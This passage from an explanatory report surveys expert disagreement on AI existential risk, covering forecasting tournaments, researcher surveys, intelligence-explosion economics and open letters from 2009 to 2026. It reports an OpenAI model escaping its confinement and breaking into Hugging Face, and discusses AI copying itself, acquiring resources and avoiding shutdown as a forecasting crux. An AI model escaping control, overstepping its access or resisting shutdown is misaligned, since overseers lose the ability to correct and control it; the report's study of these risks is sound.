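| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies because of AI | 12% | 2% |
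| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Natural hazards, such as asteroids, cause human extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The two groups gave nearly identical answers about natural hazards such as large asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists can estimate from the past record. The experts therefore don't just give higher numbers to every unlikely event.

The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, even though the superforecasters moved away from the specialists, because the specialists lowered their estimate by much more. Karger gives the change little weight, because news during the tournament may have caused it.

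The quality of the debate varied. Karger recalls an expert who relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. A reader of the announcement, citing the full report, points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Selection affected both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

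Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, knowing that nobody could prove them wrong for decades. If they had weighed the evidence impartially, four months of discussion should have changed their views. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

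The groups disagreed much less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and experts expected one in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 then rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%, so a sixfold difference remained.

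### A longer attempt with 22 people

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

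All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

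The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A negative answer would reassure the worried group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

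Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics saw only a 1% chance of an event that would raise their estimate by 0.9 points, so they expected to move very little. Even if it happened, they would still be far below the worried group's 20%. Better questions may exist, but there is a limit to how much they could be expected to narrow the gap, because people who thought a future result would probably bring them close to the other side's view should already have moved part of the way.

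Most of the worried group's other cruxes concerned progress in alignment. They would also become more worried if major powers fought a war lasting at least a year, which could set off a race to build military AI. The sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in demonstrations that AI would seek power. Near-term economic growth and most measures of AI ability, which dominate public argument, would not change either group's views much. Both groups would be influenced by whether their own peers had changed their minds.

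Since then, according to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an internal OpenAI model broke out of the software that confined it and compromised a third party without human oversight in July 2026. This is only part of what the shutdown question describes, because a model would also have to copy itself, obtain its own resources and resist being turned off. But the sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so they should count this as some evidence.

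The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Sceptics saw a 90% chance, and worried participants an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30% chance, and worried participants a 40% chance, of a wider set of very bad outcomes, including a halving of the population. They differed mainly on timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

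Someone can therefore give a forecast of 0.12% by 2100 and still be seriously concerned about AI. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 25%. In XPT, too, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between different risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces some of the remaining disagreement to general beliefs about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. XPT gives this explanation some support, because participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.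 A single discovery about AI is unlikely to change someone's view of how fragile civilisation is. Participants' short-term forecasting records do not settle the disagreement either, since the institute found no correlation between their accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

### Are the unworried unfamiliar with the arguments?

Few AI researchers have spent 80 hours studying this subject. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried, though 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

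As with ESPAI's respondents, it's unclear whether learning about the subject made people worry or worry led them to learn about it. The sceptics in the 2023 study knew the arguments well and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Unfamiliarity could explain at most part of the spread of opinion across the field, because people who have studied the subject also disagree.

A more direct test is to measure opinion before and after people hear the arguments, as Kestin and Soares (2026) did at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience.

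Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. In the second survey, 61% of respondents chose the same range as in the first, and the estimated mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change.

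| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered theirs, which is too few to establish a trend. Unlike in Field's survey, familiarity had no significant connection with people's estimates of the risk before the event, perhaps because everyone at the talk had chosen to hear about extinction. The attendees' median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in ESPAI in 2023.

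The study has other weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and people who had just listened to him may have felt pressure to agree. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Nobody measured whether the new opinions lasted. Kestin raised objections, but no sceptic gave a talk, so an equally good speaker on the other side might have moved the same newcomers down.

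### Can current methods produce AGI?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people. Most of them (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches, by building larger models and training them with more data and computing power, was unlikely to produce AGI.

Interviews later that year suggest more confidence in scaling, at least for one kind of work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. An AI system could do that and still fall short of AGI, so the two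 results are compatible. The interview sample is also small and far from random, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations.

Doubters in the interviews thought that AI still lacked something that gradual improvement wouldn't supply, such as memory, creativity or "taste", meaning the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing. A few ideas matter far more than the rest, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them in advance, so there is no set of correct answers to train a model on. One doctoral student said that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas great research depends on the exceptions.

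Those who expected scaling to work pointed to its record. A former researcher at a leading company said that people inside the laboratories remembered the objections raised two and four years earlier, and that these "just turned out to be false". One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. He described it as largely a huge search through possible ways of designing and training a model, and thought AI could do that search with enough computing power.

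AI has since passed several milestones that doubters might have thought distant. Field mentions Sakana's "AI Scientist", which has written papers good enough to pass peer review at a workshop, and a system by Andrej Karpathy that repeatedly changes a model's code, trains the model and keeps the changes that help. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is more impressive than either. However, Alpöge chose the direction of that work, and Hong found that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The 76% have not yet been proved wrong about AGI, but their confidence looks less justified than it did in 2025.

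It may never be clear which side was right, because developers have improved their training methods while also scaling up. If AGI arrives, optimists will call those changes part of the current approach and doubters will call them the missing breakthrough. The doctoral student suggested a clearer test, which is whether an AI system can propose a fundamentally new way to refine models after their initial training and show that the method works on a model with about 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). He expected AI to make such contributions within one or two years. A clear success would remove one of the doubters' main arguments, that AI can carry out research but can't originate important ideas.

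### Would automated research cause an intelligence explosion?

Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, a concern since repeated in joint statements. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted at some point in the interview that it would lead to explosive growth. These views are consistent because AI could make research much faster without each improvement making the next one come sooner.

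The doubters mainly argue that research needs more than intelligence. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The other side argues that human time is now one of the tightest limits. One company researcher thought this limit would disappear once models could reliably judge their own answers.

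People at leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues report that company researchers discuss self-improving AI regularly and that their leaders encourage it. One interviewee said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see progress earlier, people who already believe in this path are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. The interviews can't show how much each of these explains the difference. The counts behind the comparison are also rough, because one author devised the categories alone and a language model sorted some of the answers.

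Economists have tried to state precisely what the two sides disagree about. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress accelerates without extra staff or computing power if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which yearly improvements to AI's algorithms grow when the algorithms are 1% more efficient. The equivalent figure in other industries is usually well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. In the extra loop through AI's abilities, algorithms that are 1% more efficient make AI b% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable increases the yearly improvements by c%.

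If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so algorithms keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself. This might not last, because a shortage of chips or data could bring c down again.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues used real data to make a rough estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and thought it was rising. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but this does not show that AI has crossed the threshold, because the threshold assumes fixed staff and computing power and the company could have been adding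 both.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot in 2025 to find out which evidence would reduce disagreement on this question. Eight experts, who had experience of AI or of forecasting it, and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning two years with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

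Both groups then imagined that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Seeing AI do this would remove most of the disagreement between them. High scores on RE-Bench's day-long problems would not remove most of it, because many participants already expected them. With so few people, the medians could easily shift, and the eight experts were not typical AI researchers.

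AI may face this test fairly soon. METR's latest results put AI's time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it could reach a working month, a little over two doublings away, around the middle of 2027. But this horizon probably refers to tasks that AI completes half the time, and most of them have clearer goals than open-ended research. To persuade the superforecasters, AI would have to meet the higher standard of doing better than human researchers.

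### Would institutions slow the effects?

Even people who agree about the pace of AI research can disagree about how it will affect society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They expect people to keep control of important decisions, and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than base policy on the sudden arrival of superintelligence.

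The AI Futures Project replied that people had already adopted chatbots quickly, often before their employers or regulators had decided on rules. More importantly, it objected that an intelligence explosion would not depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends. Of the 20 interviewees who addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep models internal if they could greatly speed up AI research, and only four expected a public release. If companies do keep such models internal, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow AI research and might leave the public less aware of it.

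In late 2025 the two sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Their dispute is therefore largely about whether strong AGI is coming soon, which depends on the questions about scaling and automated research.

METR's pilot suggests that this is only part of the dispute. Participants also estimated the likelihood of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but the gap remained. The experts generally took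 such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Many superforecasters doubted that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the most extreme effects.

Energy use is a useful indicator here because governments already measure it and rapid industrial growth would be hard to hide. If energy use doubled in a year after AI research accelerated, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be very hard to defend. Ordinary growth would at first be weaker evidence for their view, since new factories and power stations take time to build. But if AI research ran at three times its old pace for several years and energy use still grew normally, the experts in METR's pilot would have to explain why.

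## What have researchers declared together at conferences and in open letters?

People can sign the same statement about superintelligence even if they disagree about when it will arrive or how dangerous it would be. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public that machines were unlikely to escape human control. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned of a real risk that this would happen. None of the main joint statements includes its signatories' forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The statements show what researchers were willing to say publicly at different times, not necessarily what they believed.

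### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, convened a panel in 2008 to consider AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

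Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Panellists suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer problems, such as computer viruses that use AI. However, some wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and study how likely its different versions were. The panel also broadly supported research on checking how complex systems will behave.

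Horvitz and Selman saw limits to the comparison with 1975. The biologists had faced rapid developments and a recent moratorium on some of their research, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with ethical and legal questions. Its members considered systems that might one day choose medical treatments or weapons targets, and asked whether existing law could settle who is liable when such a system does something costly that nobody foresaw. They also discussed machines that display emotions they do not have. These questions did not depend on superintelligence, so people who doubted an intelligence explosion would ever happen could still take the legal questions seriously. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the origins of that study to the panel.

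The interim report was the chairs' summary, not a statement signed by all 25 members, and it does not record how many of them were sceptical. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no need for urgent action and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He said that five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating, above all in machine perception.

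### Puerto Rico and Asilomar, 2015 to 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, organised a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. That month Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed a four-paragraph open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. They wrote that AI could help end disease and poverty, but that researchers must not create something unsafe or uncontrollable. A separate twelve-page document listed research topics. The letter gave no dates or probabilities. Even someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign it, because the research would also improve existing systems.

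The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) called the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference at Asilomar in January 2017 a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. This time the organisers wanted a list of agreed principles. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they drafted a list from published reports and revised it after surveying the attendees. Small groups then reworked it at the conference, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. Finally, the organisers surveyed everyone on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

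Requiring 90% support is a demanding standard for a single principle, but it does not mean that 90% of participants supported the whole list. If 100 people vote and ten reject each of the 23 principles, there are 230 rejections, or more than two per person on average, so it is possible that nobody agreed with every principle. Choosing between competing versions by their level of support also favours wording that few people object to.

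The "Capability Caution" principle states that, since there is no consensus, people "should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is a clear change from 2009, when the panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were improbable. However, the principle does not commit anyone to thinking that superintelligence is likely, or even possible.

Two signatories responded differently to the principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked its apparent suggestion that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that, as cryptographers do for the worst case.

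Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the list's two principles on transparency covered only harm caused by AI and the use of AI in judicial decisions. He called this "much too narrow" for systems whose actions may be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

### Two statements in 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI and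 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement required no particular action, so the company heads could sign it and carry on as before. Some newspapers suspected them of seeking publicity or favourable regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but signed the CAIS statement. He later wrote, as thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he regretted having welcomed the letter, because opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI.

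### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The next statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control. The demand is specific, but it still attracted a very broad coalition, including Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Mowshowitz reported 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000. FLI's list of open letters appears to show a total of 134,015.

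On timing, the statement's introduction says only that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". Hardin (2026) went further in FLI's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (dated March 2026 on FLI's website), writing that leading AI experts believe such systems are less than ten years away. Some experts do, but the median expert on the LEAP panel did not expect even AGI until 2050.

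The announcement also changed the definition of superintelligence. The statement's introduction says superintelligence can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's version only requires it to outperform them on most cognitive tasks. Machines could reach that threshold long before they mastered nearly all tasks, so a prohibition based on Hardin's definition would apply sooner.

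Signatories disagreed about what they had asked for. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, FLI's president at the time, said experts "want to ban it". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project signed because he thought the statement was common sense, though he accepted that it was not a detailed policy.

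Neither condition for lifting the prohibition has a threshold. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so there was no consensus that advanced AI would be safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiments suggest that even months of discussion may not produce a consensus. If a small minority of experts could block it, the prohibition might last for decades after most experts came to think superintelligence was safe.

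Public support is also hard to define. FLI published a poll of Americans alongside the statement, in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not choose unregulated development, whatever they thought about a race.

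Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a real prohibition would need a global body with almost unchecked power, which could be worse than the problem. He also did not see how existing research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed his criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

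Tegmark replied that people had been right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The writer Scott Alexander defended statements of broad principle, arguing that people first need to see that others share their concern and can then work out specific plans.

Mowshowitz added that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time. This answers the charge that the signatories wanted to stop all AI, but not Ball's worry that officials would restrict much more than necessary because they could not tell in advance which research might lead to superintelligence.

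### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made a more modest request. They noted that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, they asked governments to develop tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. The 2009 panel had doubted that anything like an intelligence explosion would happen, but in 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic said in a signed statement that it might.

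Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, linked the statement to the July breach in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She called the wording "slightly vague". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told her "they don't want a pause".

The signatories' comments suggest a wider range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind wanted to capture the benefits of "the coming intelligence explosion" while managing its risks. John Schulman signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, so that each company knows the others see it too. By September, the leading signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also included Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence.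 He warned that the plan would work only if it were international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Ball, who had joined OpenAI since criticizing the 2025 statement, also signed. This is consistent with his earlier objection to a prohibition without a workable plan, because the employees asked for help developing the means to slow down, with no commitment to use them.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than the July statement and argued that the industry should slow down. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. According to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin thinks they spoke of "pacing" AI rather than pausing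 it because many people in the industry assume that someone will eventually build anything that can be built. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, but a slower pace could allow time to develop safeguards.

Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 1. A company that races while its rival slows down gets 4, and the rival gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A slowdown that each could verify, with penalties for cheating, might solve this problem. Without that kind of slowdown, a company head can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down first.

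Governments objected more strongly than researchers did. Benedict Collins reported in a TechRadar article also titled *Pacing the Frontier* that Trump had rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up. China's government dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

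China was responding to Amodei and the other company heads in September, not to the employees' statement in July. Amodei's essay had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, which no Chinese official could be expected to endorse. The response is therefore little evidence of whether Chinese experts fear recursive self-improvement. But the employees had asked for an international effort with American support, and by mid-September the governments of both leading AI powers had publicly rejected calls to slow down.

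### The MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that it "could concentrate power and escape human control". They also wrote that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that the company is "not a safe AI company".

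The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), although CAIS's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it as having "joined a rare coalition". FLI's co-founders Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed the statement, and the institute published an article in support. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), published on the Swiss news site Watson.

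Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". They include Geoffrey Irving, who fears that AI will kill everyone, and Steven Pinker, who dismisses predictions of doom. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

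The signatories state that Anthropic warns of losing control, without saying that they expect it themselves. Someone who considers the danger imaginary can therefore still accuse Anthropic of not acting on its own warnings. The signatories give no date or probability and do not ask any company to stop its research.

According to *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), experts agree that the pursuit of recursive self-improvement "will rapidly create systems we cannot control". Aguirre attributed a similar belief to "most experts". Surveys and interviews do not support this. Fewer than a third of the ESPAI respondents asked in 2023 thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be correct, and most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 doubted that automated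 AI research would lead to explosive growth. Opinion may have changed since then, but FLI cites no newer survey.

The institute also quotes the statement as calling for curbs on Anthropic's "political influence" and its "bid for technological dominance". Neither phrase appears in the published version, so the institute may have been quoting an earlier draft.

The prisoner's dilemma is a partial defence of Anthropic. A company that would slow down if its rivals did can honestly warn about a race while taking part in it. In September Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, without waiting for its competitors. CAIS alleges that the company dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, a change that competition might explain. CAIS also alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Competition is a poor excuse for that,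 because laws that bind every company are one way out of the dilemma.

### Why signatures are not survey results

| Joint position | On timing | On outcome | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | No date; progress somewhat disappointing | Loss of control unlikely | Research and reassurance of the public |
| Open letter, 2015 | No date | Large benefits, if AI stays controllable | Research |
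| Asilomar principles, 2017 | No strong assumptions about AI's limits | Possibly a profound change in the history of life | Planning and care |
| Pause letter, 2023 | No date | Possible loss of control | A six-month pause |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No date | Risk of extinction | Global priority |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Companies aim for it within a decade | Concerns up to extinction | Prohibition with two conditions |
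| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Companies may be close to automating AI research | Real risk of losing control | Tools for a joint slowdown |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, 2026 | No date | Repeats Anthropic's warning of lost control | Rejection of Anthropic's bid for power |

Part of the apparent rise in alarm among AI researchers in the table comes from differences in who took part. An AI association picked the 2009 panel, only company employees could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and anyone could sign the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Most of the latter's 134,015 signatures presumably came from members of the public.

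The totals are also hard to interpret because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. Suppose 500 people sign a letter at each of two companies with 5,000 employees. If only 500 employees saw the letter at the first company and all 5,000 saw it at the second, support among those who saw it was 100% at the first and 10% at the second. ESPAI also has a low response rate, but its organisers know how many people they invited and can compare respondents with non-respondents. Surveys also let respondents disagree, and 24% of those in the AAAI's 2025 survey did not share the majority view on scaling.

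On the day it was published, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so these numbers may reflect where the letter circulated, or where employees felt free to sign, as much as where they were worried. The signatories included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, and 267 signed anonymously.

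The total reached 1,171 soon afterwards and 1,386 by September. Only about 250 people had signed since the first day, although the breach at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the calls by company heads for a slowdown had received enormous attention by then. Most employees who were willing to sign had probably heard about the letter before its publication.

The signatories' names are better evidence than the totals because they show what particular people will support in public, though missing names are much harder to interpret. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, but neither was among the leading names on *Pacing the Frontier*. But Stephanie Chan of Google, who signed it, cited Hassabis as a public supporter of the ability to slow down, and less than two months later Altman called for a slowdown.

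## How do legal scholars think the law should change for human-level AI?

The joint statements call for governments to fund research, slow AI development or forbid some of it, but they hardly mention what a court should do when an AI system injures someone or breaks a contract. Legal scholars have written much about this, but there appears to be no survey of them on anything like the scale of ESPAI, and so no figures comparable to the 50% date for HLMI or the 5% median for extinction. The main proposals come from individual scholars, and it is unknown how many of their colleagues agree.

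### What surveys of lawyers show

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter describe asking more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world how the law should protect future generations. There were 516 respondents, 89% of them professors, according to Riley Harris's summary of the survey. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. They also considered whether the law has predictable, feasible ways to influence the world more than 100 years from now.

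For AI, 56% thought it does, the lowest share for any of the seven topics the Environmental Law Institute lists, compared with 84% for climate change and 66% for nuclear war. These answers are weak evidence about human-level AI, because the question concerned a period so distant that even ESPAI's date of 2116 for FAOL will have passed a hundred years after the survey. Someone who answered no might also have doubted that anyone can predict AI so far ahead, rather than doubting the law.

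A more relevant question in the survey was who could have standing, the right to bring a case in court. Just over a third of the academics saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to sentient AI (AI that can feel pleasure and pain) if it existed. By comparison, 59% saw one for animals and 74% for the environment. The AI figure comes from *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021), so the answers predate ChatGPT.

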